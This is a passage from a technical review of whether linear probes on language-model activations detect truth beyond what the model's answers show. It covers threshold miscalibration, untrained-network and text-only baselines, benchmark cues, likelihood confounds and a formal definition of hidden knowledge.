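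The leads come from unrounded scores, so they differ slightly from leads calculated from the table's other rows. The 95% confidence interval for the lead is 0.057 to 0.096 for the smallest model and about 0 to 0.019 for the largest, where the probe's advantage is barely distinguishable from zero.

Free-form accuracy drops at 8 billion parameters for a different reason. In 113 of the 1,200 trials, the model's reply contained neither YES nor NO, which counted as wrong. The model got 93.7% of the others right. A probe compared only with the free-form answers would seem to have a large lead, mostly because of replies in the wrong format.

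The probe's weights improve on the model's own weights, u, only in the smallest model. Villuri and colleagues measured the gap between the average scores of valid and invalid conclusions, in standard deviations. In the model with 0.6 billion parameters, the gap was 1.72 for the logit difference and 2.28 for the probe. In the model with 4 billion, it was 3.74 for both.

### What the probe picks up

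A high AUROC on this task could come from recognising foils as odd claims, whatever the premises are, rather than from checking the logic. Villuri and colleagues tested this by removing the premises from the prompt and training a probe on the resulting activations. The probe's AUROC was 0.817, compared with 0.962 when the premises were present, so much of what it detects is in the conclusion itself.

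The share varies by type of foil. For foils made by adding a negation, the probe without premises reached 0.933. For foils that swap the roles of two things but keep the same words, it fell to 0.592, while the probe with premises reached 0.915, so the activations contain information about whether these conclusions follow. But the overall figure of 0.964 overstates how well the smallest model checks arguments. The 0.887 for the logit difference probably does too, since the model receives the same sentences when it is asked for an answer.

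### Repairing the answers with one number

If the smallest model's main problem is its threshold, adjusting that threshold should close most of its gap with the probe. Villuri and colleagues fitted a threshold to the logit differences on 29 structures and applied it to the thirtieth, again repeating this for all 30. The best threshold was about 2.93, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. The probe's accuracy was 89.8%, so the new threshold closed about 31 points of the probe's 40-point lead over the model's answers. Closing the other 9 points would require a better ranking than the logit differences provide.

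Setting the threshold at the median worked equally well, with 81.0% accuracy. This needs no labelled examples, but it requires knowing that half of the conclusions are valid, which someone checking real text would rarely know.

A threshold fitted with one wording of the question works less well with another. Accuracy was between 77% and 83% when the two wordings had similar offsets, and between 63% and 75% when their offsets differed by two standard deviations. A user would have to refit the threshold for each prompt.

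Another standard correction failed. It replaces the statement with a meaningless placeholder, measures which answer the model prefers, and subtracts that preference from later scores. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* cites earlier work in which similar corrections greatly improved accuracy. In this experiment, accuracy reached only 55.9%, and the estimated preference varied by two standard deviations depending on the placeholder. The model's lean towards YES seems to depend on the prompt containing a real argument.

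The lean also predates the model's training on human preferences. The base version of the 0.6-billion-parameter model already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations and an AUROC of 0.91. The 4-billion-parameter base version had almost no offset.

### Worked examples and reasoning

Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect as the fitted threshold. Villuri and colleagues took the examples from two structures and tested the smallest model on the other 28, which gave 1,120 trials. With the examples, the AUROC of the logit difference rose only slightly, from 0.880 to 0.893, but the offset fell from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01 and accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.9%. The examples changed the order of the trials somewhat (the rank correlation between the two conditions was 0.79), but they mostly helped by moving the logit differences so that about half were above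 zero.

This fits Kadavath and colleagues' finding that examples improve calibration more than AUROC. It also supports the earlier explanation of why a new threshold helped Marks and Tegmark's five-example prompt so little. A few-shot prompt can be much more accurate than a zero-shot one even if the model learns little about the task from the examples. Adding examples can therefore greatly shrink a probe's lead over the model's answers, even though the model's information about the statements has hardly changed.

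Letting the model reason improved accuracy more than either repair. When the smallest model could write up to 2,048 tokens before answering, its accuracy was 90.2%, about the same as the 89.8% of a probe trained on its activations with more than a thousand labelled examples. Without reasoning, no single threshold on the logit difference came close to this. The extra text probably lets the model work out something it has not yet computed when it must answer in one word, though Villuri and colleagues did not investigate how. The probe still took much less compute to run.

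### Wordings and labels

The threshold also explains much of the effect of prompt wording. Villuri and colleagues tested five models (0.6 to 8 billion parameters) with three phrasings of the question, four sets of answer labels and two orders of the options, for a total of 120 combinations. In the 90 that used meaningful words as labels, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew (rank correlation −0.93). Once the offset exceeded about two standard deviations, accuracy was at chance no matter how good the ranking was.

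The AUROC of the logit difference varied much less across wordings than accuracy did. On Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, accuracy ranged from 87% to 92%, while the AUROC ranged only from 0.954 to 0.968. Correcting the threshold for each wording removed most of the variation in accuracy. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation of accuracy fell from 10.7 percentage points to 2.2.

In the other 30 combinations, the model had to answer with an arbitrary symbol, such as "B" if the premises supported the conclusion and "A" if they did not. This reversed the larger models' rankings. With one order of the options, the 4-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.03, so its logit difference was nearly always higher for the foil. The model evidently distinguished valid from invalid conclusions but swapped the symbols. A new threshold can't fix a reversed ranking, and accuracy stayed at about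 50% after the threshold correction.

Reversing the sign of the score would turn an AUROC of 0.03 into 0.97, but knowing to reverse it requires labelled examples. P(True) prompts often use the letters A and B, so researchers should check for AUROCs below 0.5 before concluding that a probe has found something the outputs lack. The usual prompt is probably less prone to reversed scores because it prints "True" and "False" next to the letters and gives "True" the letter A.

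### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers are no better than chance, the AUROCs of the logit difference and of a probe can help show why. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases.

| Case | Logit difference | Probe | What would improve the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High AUROC | High AUROC | A new threshold, or a prompt that moves the scores |
| Concealed | AUROC near 0.5 | High AUROC | Only a method that reads the activations |
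| Absent | Low AUROC | Low AUROC | Neither a new threshold nor a linear probe |

"Concealed" means only that the hidden states contain information that the model's own weights for the two answer tokens don't extract; it doesn't imply intent. On the logic task, the smallest model is mainly miscalibrated, and the concealed part is small (the lead of 0.076).

Villuri and colleagues built a second task to test whether the method would find nothing when there was nothing to find. An ant starts at a fixed point and makes a series of moves, such as three units to the left, and the candidate answer states a final position. The false answers are other ants' correct final positions, so the answer alone doesn't reveal whether it is true. Without the moves, a probe scored exactly 0.500.

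The smallest model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the logit difference had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581. Neither is much evidence that the model had computed the ant's position. On paths of two or three moves, the logit difference had an AUROC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704.

The result for short paths complicates the paper's main conclusion. Villuri and colleagues describe the concealed part as thin, with a range of 0.008 to 0.076. But the probe's lead on short paths was 0.118, larger than any lead on the logic task, and the logit difference was close to chance. This result looks the most like concealment of any they report. However, the probe's AUROC was only 0.704, so the information missing from the outputs was weak and concerned a problem the model had partly solved.

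Even when a model usually answers correctly, a probe may help on particular items. The 4-billion-parameter model gave 82 wrong answers on the logic task, and the probe got 63.4% of those right, about 52. Overall, the probe was right 95.0% of the time and the model 93.2%, a difference of only 22 trials, so the probe must have been wrong on about 30 trials that the model got right. The probe's corrections would be useful to someone who could tell in advance which of the two to trust on each item, but the overall scores don't help with that.

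The probe's 0.076 lead over the logit difference also can't be attributed to concealment alone, because some of it may come from what the probe learned from its labels. In each round, the probe trained on 1,160 labelled conclusions, while the logit difference used none.

The experiment has other limits, most of which Villuri and colleagues state. The tasks are synthetic and in English, and the largest model has 8 billion parameters. They didn't alter the activations to test whether shifting the threshold inside the model changes its answers. The logic task is also about whether a conclusion follows from given premises, not whether a statement is true of the world. A model may carry a recalled fact to its last layer more or less reliably than the result of checking an argument. Villuri and colleagues also found that, when models write their own conclusions, simple features of the text can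 match or beat probes.

### Comparisons on factual statements

The closest comparison on factual statements comes from *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, which uses Azaria and Mitchell's dataset. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, P(True) with six examples in the prompt, a linear probe, and a larger neural-network probe all had AUROCs of at least 0.96. In 2023, a probe had beaten OPT-6.7b's few-shot answers by 17 points on a version of this dataset.

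The newer study uses a better model and measures ranking, so a misplaced threshold can't lower the score. Although the probes' training data covered all the topics and the reported layer was the best of six, the probes had no clear lead. All three methods score near the maximum, so the dataset is too easy to show small differences between them on this model. However, rewording the statements lowered P(True)'s score more than the probes' scores.

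Liu and colleagues found larger leads in an earlier study comparing output probabilities with linear probes on two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. For BoolQ (yes-no questions) and CREAK (true and false claims), they normalised the probabilities of "true" and "false" as above. For SciQ (science questions), they compared the probabilities of a correct answer and a wrong one. The table gives accuracy in percent.

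| Dataset | GPT2-XL, output probabilities | GPT2-XL, probe | GPT-J, output probabilities | GPT-J, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| SciQ | 76.1 | 78.8 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| CREAK | 51.1 | 63.5 | 50.4 | 71.0 |

The probe is more accurate on every dataset, but by a wide margin only on CREAK. An accuracy of 50.4% could come from a model that ranks true statements above false ones but has a bad threshold, or from a model with no information. Liu and colleagues reported no AUROC, so we can't tell from the table which explanation is right. They used one prompt template per experiment and thought better prompts probably exist, especially for CREAK.

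They found that when the probe and the output probabilities disagreed, one of them was usually unsure. The output probabilities were often confidently wrong where the probe gave a score near the middle, so Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probe's success to better calibration. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong were common only on CREAK. On BoolQ and SciQ, the output was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse.

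They also combined the two in a weighted average, choosing the weight on 500 separate examples. The average was more accurate than the probe alone in four of the six cases, and on SciQ with GPT-J it raised accuracy from 88.6% to 90.5%. In those four cases, the output probabilities contained information that the probe had missed. This would be surprising if a probe recovered everything the model had computed and the output were a degraded part of it.

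Some recent studies report that probes far outperform baselines drawn from the model's outputs, but those baselines don't include P(True) or a logit difference. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models multi-step arithmetic problems, some with a wrong result inserted at an earlier step. Probes detected the inserted errors with an AUROC above 0.98 on all five model variants. Six signals from the output probabilities, including how spread out they were and how likely the model's own text was, reached at most 0.70.

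These signals measure how sure the model is of the words it is writing. A model that correctly adds up numbers from a wrong earlier step may be quite sure of what it writes. Asking the model whether the earlier step was correct, and reading the logits for the two answers, would have matched the probe's training task more closely. The probe itself was close to chance at predicting which inserted errors would lead to a wrong final answer, so detecting an error did not show whether the model would recover from it.

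*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports AUROCs from 0.904 to 1.000 for linear probes on three models and four datasets, while methods based on sampling never exceeded 0.541. The sampling methods have the model answer the question several times and measure how much the answers differ, without using the answer that the dataset supplies. A true and a false answer to the same question therefore get the same score, apart from random variation between samples, so the AUROC has to be close to 0.5. Aiersilan points out this mismatch and doesn't treat the low scores as a weakness of sampling in general. Reading P(True) for the supplied answer would have been a more demanding baseline, and it needs only one pass through the model for each answer.

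## Untrained networks and classifiers that see only the text

Asking a model whether a statement is true and reading its output probabilities both draw on what the model learned in training. A probe could beat both methods only because of how the statements are worded, or because its classifier is flexible enough to fit almost any labels. Untrained networks and text-only classifiers test for this. Neither contains any facts about the world, so if one of them scores well above chance, the answers can be predicted from the dataset without such knowledge.

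### What random weights preserve

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) built untrained networks by drawing the weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. Such a network has no information about Morocco, but its activations still depend on the words in the sentence, and a probe can often recover those words.

A simplified calculation shows why a linear probe can detect individual words in an untrained network's activations. Suppose each word has a random vector of 4,096 numbers, scaled to length 1, and a sentence's vector is the sum of its words' vectors. A linear probe for "Peru" uses the vector for "Peru" as its weights. It multiplies the sentence's vector by those weights, number by number, and adds up the products. If "Peru" is in the sentence, that word contributes exactly 1. Any other word contributes a small random amount, positive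 or negative, typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. The seven other words in "The city of Agadir is located in Peru" together contribute about 0.04, so the total is close to 1 with "Peru" and close to 0 without it. A real untrained transformer mixes the vectors in a more complicated way, but much of the information about which words are present remains.

A probe on an untrained network can learn labels that depend on which words are present, but not where cities are. Suppose its score is the sum of a contribution from the city and one from the country. It ranks "Agadir is in Morocco" above "Agadir is in Peru" only if Morocco contributes more than Peru, and "Lima is in Peru" above "Lima is in Morocco" only if Peru contributes more than Morocco. These can't both be true, so no such probe gets all four statements right. A more flexible classifier could memorise the pairs, but that wouldn't help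 with cities missing from its training data.

### Earlier results with random networks

Researchers encountered this problem before truth probes existed. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, trained classifiers to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of trained and untrained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. The table gives accuracy in percent, using the first layer of each network. The last column is the score from always guessing a word's most common tag.

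| Labelled data for the classifier | Untrained network | Trained language model | Most common tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 93.7 | 96.7 | 89.9 |
| 1% of it | 74.5 | 94.8 | 81.8 |

With all the labels, the classifier scored only three points higher on the trained network than on the untrained one. Zhang and Bowman suspected that it was recovering the neighbouring words from the activations and memorising which tags went with which combinations. To check, they trained classifiers to name the neighbouring words, and these did better on the untrained networks than on any trained one. With few labels, the classifier saw too few combinations to memorise, and its score on the untrained network fell below that of the simple guess. An untrained network is therefore a harder baseline to beat when labels are plentiful.

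In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) used random weights to combine trained word vectors into sentence vectors. Across ten tasks, their best random method trailed the trained encoder InferSent by 1.7 points on average and beat another trained encoder, SkipThought, by 0.4. The random methods did best when the task depended on particular words. One of them scored 97.1% at identifying which of 1,000 words a sentence contained, against 93.5% for InferSent. The same method scored 49.8%, which is chance, at detecting whether two adjacent words had been swapped, while SkipThought reached 69.4%.

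Transformers show the same split between labels that can be read directly from the input and labels that a network has to compute. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), probes predicted the properties of molecules from a small transformer that designs them. On drug-likeness, the probe scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained copy, and the copy trailed by at most 0.036 on any property. Only the trained network could generate good molecules, so training had changed much that the probes didn't detect. *Inside the Loop* (2026) reports the opposite result on a task that requires following a chain of links between 16 nodes, where probes on an untrained model stayed within 0.008 of chance.

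Large language models with random weights also tend to score a little above chance. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched the activations of three models for features, small groups of dimensions that respond to a recognisable kind of word. The search scored 0.76 to 0.84 on the trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 on random versions, where 0.5 is chance. The paper explains the above-chance scores on the random versions by similarities between the input vectors that persist through the random layers. So 0.5 is not always the right baseline for a probe, even when the network has learned nothing.

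### The direct test on truth

Bao and colleagues ran this control for truth probes. They gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights, took activations from layer 12 for statements about which class an animal belongs to, and trained four kinds of probe on 70% of the statements. On the other 30%, logistic regression and a support vector machine (another linear classifier) had AUROCs of 0.50, a small neural network 0.52, and the mean-difference probe 0.58. With the trained weights, all four reached 1.0.

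They concluded that a truth direction comes from pretraining and that simple probes can't construct one by themselves. The evidence is strong for this dataset, because a lead of 0.42 or more is far too large for the classifier's fitting power to explain, and the wording of the animal statements evidently reveals little about whether they are true.

The 0.58 comes from one dataset and one layer, and it could reflect a faint cue in the wording or just noise. Bao and colleagues chose layer 12 because the trained model separates true from false statements best there, but there is no reason to expect an untrained network to do best at the same layer. In Zhang and Bowman's experiment with 1% of the labels, the untrained network did worse at deeper layers, scoring 79.1% at the input vectors, 74.5% at the first layer and 68.7% at the second. A middle layer combined with a modest number of labels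 may therefore be close to the worst case for a random network, and a probe nearer the input might have found more.

The test also gives no evidence about datasets whose wording predicts the label, where the untrained-network control matters most. That control seems to be rare in truth probing, so for most published probes we don't know what an untrained network would have scored.

Comparing checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, gives more detail than testing a single random network. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, researchers added a disturbance to the activations of a 32-billion-parameter model and used probes to detect it. The probes' accuracy was 18.3% before training and 76.9% after 8.4 billion tokens. With a disturbance twice as strong, accuracy on the untrained model was 30.5%. Comparing checkpoints with truth labels would show when in training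 the information appears.

Probing the early layers of the trained model is a substitute that takes less work, since those layers contain the words but have done little computation. On the logic task described earlier, Villuri and colleagues found that their probe's AUROC was at most 0.60 through layer 4 of the smallest model and reached 0.95 by layer 16. If the probe were using a cue in the wording alone, its AUROC would probably have risen sooner.

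### Classifiers that see only the words

A text-only baseline is easier to run than an untrained network because it needs only the statements and their labels. Pranjal Garg's *How High Is 0.6?* uses one to reanalyse Marks and Tegmark's results. The classifier's input is the sequences of one or two words and of two to four characters in each statement, with rarer sequences weighted more heavily. Garg tried several classifiers, from a linear one to a neural network, and kept the one that did best on a held-out part of the training data.

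The text-only classifier scored near chance on most datasets when it was trained and tested on statements from the same one. It got 46% on city locations, with a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 52%. Marks and Tegmark had picked the country in each false statement with a probability equal to its share of the true statements, so that a statement ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other. The classifier did somewhat better on miscellaneous claims (62%) and on Spanish translations (65%, but with an interval of 52% to 76%).

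The text-only classifier got 99% on "larger than" comparisons and 97% on "smaller than". Unlike the labels for city locations, these labels can be predicted by adding up contributions from the words. A statement such as "Ninety-one is larger than fifty-two" is true if the first number is larger, so a classifier needs only a positive weight for large numbers at the start and a negative one for large numbers after "than". It can identify a number's position from two-word runs such as "than fifty". A probe that scores 99% on these statements after training on similar ones therefore provides almost no evidence that the model represents truth.

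Garg also measured how much of the available room above the text-only score a probe fills:

share of room filled = (probe's score − text-only score) / (1 − text-only score)

The share is the probe's accuracy minus the text-only classifier's, divided by 1 (a perfect score) minus the text-only classifier's. If the probe gets 97% and the text-only classifier 49%, the share is 0.48 / 0.51, or 0.94. If the text-only classifier had scored 95%, the same probe's share would have been only 0.4.

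### Transfer, and scores below chance

Testing on a different dataset is more informative, because wording patterns learned on one dataset rarely help on another. Garg trained the text-only classifier on the same source datasets as Marks and Tegmark's mean-difference probes and tested it, unchanged, on the same targets. The table shows accuracy for the classifier and for the published probes on LLaMA-2 13B and 70B.

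| Training statements | Test statements | Words alone | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and their negations | Negated Spanish translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The probes in the first two rows have learned something that the words of the training statements can't supply. The sizes of numbers have no bearing on what a Spanish word means, so a probe that gets 97% must be using something the model computes for both kinds of statement. This is the best evidence from text-only baselines that truth probes pick up more than wording.

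The classifier in the last row does worse than guessing because it learns from the "larger than" statements that a statement is true when the larger number comes first. In "smaller than" statements, such as "Ninety-one is smaller than fifty-two", that order makes the statement false, so the classifier gets every one wrong. Reversing all its answers would make them correct, as with the swapped symbols in the logic task.

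The 7% score mentioned earlier, for the probe on the 13-billion-parameter model, reflects nearly the same mistake. When Marks and Tegmark plotted that model's activations, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", but in the 70-billion-parameter model they separated along a shared direction.

The 0.35 in the third row has a more accidental cause. Each negated city statement repeats a city–country pair from the original set with "not" added, which reverses its label. None of the text-only classifiers could predict the location of a city they had not seen, so Garg's selection step had little basis for choosing among them. The classifier selected happened to be a flexible one that had memorised some of the training pairs, so it answered wrongly on their negations. A linear classifier, which couldn't memorise the pairs, got 0.47. The 70-billion-parameter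 probe's 0.37 could have a related cause, since it also trained on city–country pairs that reappear in the test with reversed labels.

A probe's lead over the text-only score can be misleading when that score is below chance. In the last row, the 13-billion-parameter probe scores 7 points higher than the text-only classifier but is wrong 93% of the time. In such cases, Garg doesn't calculate how much of the possible improvement over the text-only score the probe achieves, and also compares the probe with chance.

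A text-only score also depends on the classifier and the features it sees. In principle, the text contains all the information in the activations, so a stronger classifier could raise the baseline. A classifier built on a pretrained model, such as Azaria and Mitchell's BERT baseline, also uses some knowledge from pretraining, so its score no longer isolates the effect of wording. On the logic task, Villuri and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.642 from a general-purpose text encoder and 0.759 from a much simpler measure, the word overlap between the conclusion and the premises. Both are well below the probe's 0.964, but using only the encoder would have underestimated how much the wording reveals.

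### Cues in popular benchmarks

Marks and Tegmark built their datasets to avoid such cues, but many benchmarks of true and false answers contain stronger ones. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 benchmarks with a linear classifier given six features of each answer but not the question. The features were the number of negations, whether the answer began with one, the rate of hedging words, the number of words, their average length and how often words were repeated.

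On TruthfulQA, a widely used test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, the six features had an AUROC of 0.715 and an accuracy of 68.9%. Negation mattered most, and without the negation features the AUROC fell to 0.592. The true answer to a question about a misconception is often a denial. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that this makes negation a natural part of the right answers, but a probe could still use it to tell true answers from false ones.

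The problem is much worse on HaluEval QA, a set of accurate and hallucinated answers, where the six features had an AUROC of 0.973. The hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3, so a probe could score well by tracking length. HaluBench, another benchmark, takes 10,000 of its 14,900 test items from HaluEval QA and therefore has the same length cue. The features had an AUROC of only 0.525 on BoolQ, the yes-no questions that Liu and colleagues used.

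Namjoo and colleagues reduce these cues by removing pairs of answers. They score each pair by how strongly it reinforces the cues found across the dataset, remove the pair that does so most, refit the classifier and repeat until its AUROC falls below a chosen limit. They then restore any pairs that don't raise it back above the limit. On TruthfulQA, this kept 476 of 790 pairs and lowered the AUROC to 0.528. A probe that beat chance on the smaller set would be less likely to be relying on these cues, although cues outside the six features could remain.

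### Likely text and true text

A probe could appear to detect truth by tracking a text's wording or how likely the text is. A language model learns to predict text, so its activations should reflect likelihood, and true statements are often likelier than false ones. Comparing the probe with an untrained network or a text-only classifier can't rule out that it tracks likelihood, because the model learns likelihood in training.

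Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that the 70-billion-parameter model gave it. The correlation was 0.85 on the city statements and 0.95 on the Spanish translations, but −0.63 and −0.89 on the negated versions. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country is "France", which makes the statement false. A probe that tracked likelihood should therefore fail on the negated statements.

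"The Geometry of Truth" reports a test of whether truth probes only measure how likely the text is. LLaMA-13B wrote 10,000 nonfactual passages of up to 100 tokens, each ending in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely, and a probe was trained to tell the two endings apart. This probe did well on some true/false datasets, including the one about Spanish translations, but worse than chance on datasets where likelihood and truth conflict. Probes trained on both statements about cities and their negations classified negated statements about Spanish translations with at least 96% accuracy, so they can't have been measuring likelihood alone.

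A probe direction derived from likely and unlikely text, rather than from true and false statements, can still change a model's truth judgments. Marks and Tegmark added probe directions to a model's activations while it judged Spanish translations, and measured how far its answers moved. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does real truths. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the mean-difference direction from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70, compared with 0.85 for the direction from statements about cities and their negations. In the reverse experiment, which makes true statements look false, the scores were 0.54 and 0.97, respectively.

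So a direction that classifies truth poorly can still change the model's verdicts considerably. Marks and Tegmark list the reason for this as an open question, and suggest that the high correlation between truth and likelihood on the Spanish translations may be responsible. Repeating the experiment on the negated translations, where the correlation is −0.89, would help answer the question.

Even if a probe isn't detecting likelihood, Marks and Tegmark suggest it could be detecting "close association", the sense in which Beijing and China go together. Like likelihood, association would correlate positively with truth on the city statements and negatively on their negations, so it would also explain why a probe trained on cities scores 0.37 on negated cities. Marks and Tegmark therefore recommend training on statements together with their opposites, which makes a feature like association useless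 to the probe.

### When the model writes the answer

The probes discussed so far judge statements supplied to the model. Other probes predict whether the model's own answer will be right, and the question alone can be enough to predict that.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compares a probe on the last token of the question with four baselines, using 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Some concern events after the models' training data ends, and nearly all of these name a year. Qwen3-1.7B answered 47.3% of the questions about earlier events correctly and 19.5% of those about later ones, so a classifier could do well just by noticing a recent date. The first baseline uses only the question's words, and the second uses features such as its length and any year it names. The third adds the question's subject to those features,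 and the fourth also adds a human estimate of its difficulty.

On Qwen3-1.7B, the probe beat the best baseline by 2.4 percentage points across all questions and by 3.0 on questions about earlier events, but trailed it by 2.5 on obscure questions about earlier events. These differences are smaller than the variation between test folds. The comparison also slightly favours the probe, because its score is the best of 29 layers while the baseline's is the best of four.

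The result was different for Llama 3.2 3B, where the probe led by 21 to 25 points on two other sets of trivia questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. The probe also kept most of its signal when Kazei trained it on one dataset and tested it on another. Llama 3's training included a stage that taught it to refuse questions it tended to get confidently wrong, and Kazei notes that the reports on the other models describe nothing similar. Whether that stage caused the difference is untested. Since a probe can add almost nothing on one model and a lot on another of similar size, the text-only comparison has to be repeated for each model.

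Once the model has written its answer, the answer's appearance is another cue to whether it is correct. Villuri and colleagues had models write the conclusion of a logical argument instead of judging one, then trained probes on the activations to predict whether the conclusion was correct. Their baseline was a classifier that used ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, its format and whether it looked complete.

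They first labelled answers as correct if they shared enough keywords with the reference conclusion. On held-out material, the ten features had an AUROC of 0.870 and the probe 0.856. Two language models then judged the answers more carefully, agreeing in at least 99% of cases. With these labels, on the 4-billion-parameter model, the ten features reached 0.947 under a strict standard of correctness and the probe 0.818. Under a lenient standard, the scores were 0.970 and 0.837. Adding the activations to the ten features did not improve the results.

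The ten features did well because these models mostly failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which a reader can spot without checking the logic. The features might do much worse on larger models that write fluent wrong answers.

The crude labels from keyword matching made matters worse. They marked 15.7% of the answers as correct, while the strict judges marked only 5.5%. Because the keyword labels depend partly on how an answer looks, any activation that reflects its appearance will seem to predict correctness, even on new material. Probing before the model started writing didn't help either, since four features of the problem's difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat every such probe on held-out material.

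Villuri and colleagues argue that this design can't show whether the activations contain information about correctness, because the probe can more easily get the same score from the written answer. They therefore switched to one-word verdicts on supplied conclusions, where the form of the answer doesn't indicate whether it is correct.

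## Measuring hidden knowledge as a gap between internal and external scores

A probe can score well by recognising hard questions, without any information about a particular answer. Comparing several answers to the same question removes this shortcut, because the question is equally hard for all of them. Gekhman and colleagues defined hidden knowledge using such comparisons and measured it in three models.

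### Early estimates of the gap

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) reported a 40% difference between probe accuracy and generation accuracy for LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, but the two accuracies come from different tasks. To measure probe accuracy, Li and colleagues paired each question with its supplied answers and trained classifiers to label the 5,918 resulting pairs true or false. The best classifier labeled 83.3% correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. Generation accuracy measures the answers the model writes itself. Rejecting a false answer is easier than composing a true one, so a difference would probably appear even in a model whose outputs reflected everything it had computed. Li and colleagues also split the data at random by pair rather than by question, so a probe could be trained on one answer to a question and tested on another answer to the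 same question.

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison by having a probe choose the best of 30 answers a model had written. They also reported that a model can encode the right answer while writing a wrong one.

Gekhman and colleagues considered such results only hints of hidden knowledge, because nobody had defined the term. They also objected to tests that classify statements one at a time. A probe could pass these tests by detecting the model's uncertainty, and a model can recognise a wrong answer without knowing the right one.

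### K, K* and hidden knowledge

For one question, Gekhman and colleagues take the plausible answers and pair every correct one with every incorrect one. K is the share of these pairs that a score puts in the right order:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

Two correct answers and four incorrect ones make eight pairs, so a score that ranks the correct answer higher in six of them has a K of 0.75. Random scores would give an average K of 0.5. In the full definition, K for a fact is the average over different phrasings of the question. K* is 1 if K is 1, and 0 otherwise. The average K* over many questions is the share of questions on which every correct answer outranks every incorrect one.

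K resembles AUROC, but AUROC usually pools the answers to all questions. Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each, getting nine answers right on the first and one right on the second. A score that reflects only the model's confidence about the question might be near 0.9 for every answer to the first and near 0.2 for every answer to the second, with random differences within each group. Its pooled AUROC would be about 0.90, since most correct answers belong to the first question and most wrong ones to the second. But its K would be about 0.5 on both questions, because the differences between its values for right and wrong answers to the same question are random.

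An internal score may use anything the model computes, including hidden states. An external score may use only the probabilities the model gives to tokens. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if

average K of an internal score > highest average K of any external score + Δ

Here Δ is an allowance for chance variation, which Gekhman and colleagues set with a significance test. The left side needs only one good internal score, but the right side covers every possible external score. The definition also requires that no score is trained on the facts used to test it.

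### The Volvo B58

Gekhman and colleagues illustrate the definition with the question of which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table shows the scores for six answers, using Gemma-2-9B. "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" are correct.

| Answer | Answer likelihood | Length-normalised likelihood | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | ≈0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
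| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | ≈0 | 0.041 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| K | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 1 |

By answer likelihood, "Volvo" ranks above three of the four wrong answers and below "BMW". "Volvo Buses" ranks last of the six answers, so K is 3/8.

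Length-normalised likelihood is the likelihood raised to the power 1/n, where n is the number of tokens, so that long answers aren't penalised for their length. Here it moves "BMW Group" just above "Volvo", which lowers K to 2/8.

P(True) scores "Volvo Buses" above three wrong answers and level with "BMW Group", and it scores "Volvo" above two. A tie counts as a failure in K, so K is 5/8. The probe scores both correct answers above all the wrong ones.

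Each score depends on which answers are compared. If "Volvo" and "BMW engines" were the only candidates, all four scores would rank them correctly.

### The study

The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from facts in Wikidata. Gekhman and colleagues kept four relations: who a person is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician and who wrote a book. The answers are hard to guess, whereas a question about a capital city has only about 200 possible answers. After filtering, each model had about 1,700 test questions.

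The models were Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, all instruction-tuned. For each question, the researchers took the model's greedy answer, which uses the most likely token at every step, and sampled 1,000 more answers from the model. For the 64% of questions where the dataset's own answer was missing, they added it. Another model, Qwen2.5 14B, judged which answers were correct. The researchers checked 1,080 of its verdicts by hand and estimated its accuracy at over 99%. On questions about manufacturers, however, about 9% of the answers it accepted were wrong. A few such errors change K only slightly, but a single one can change K* from 1 to 0.

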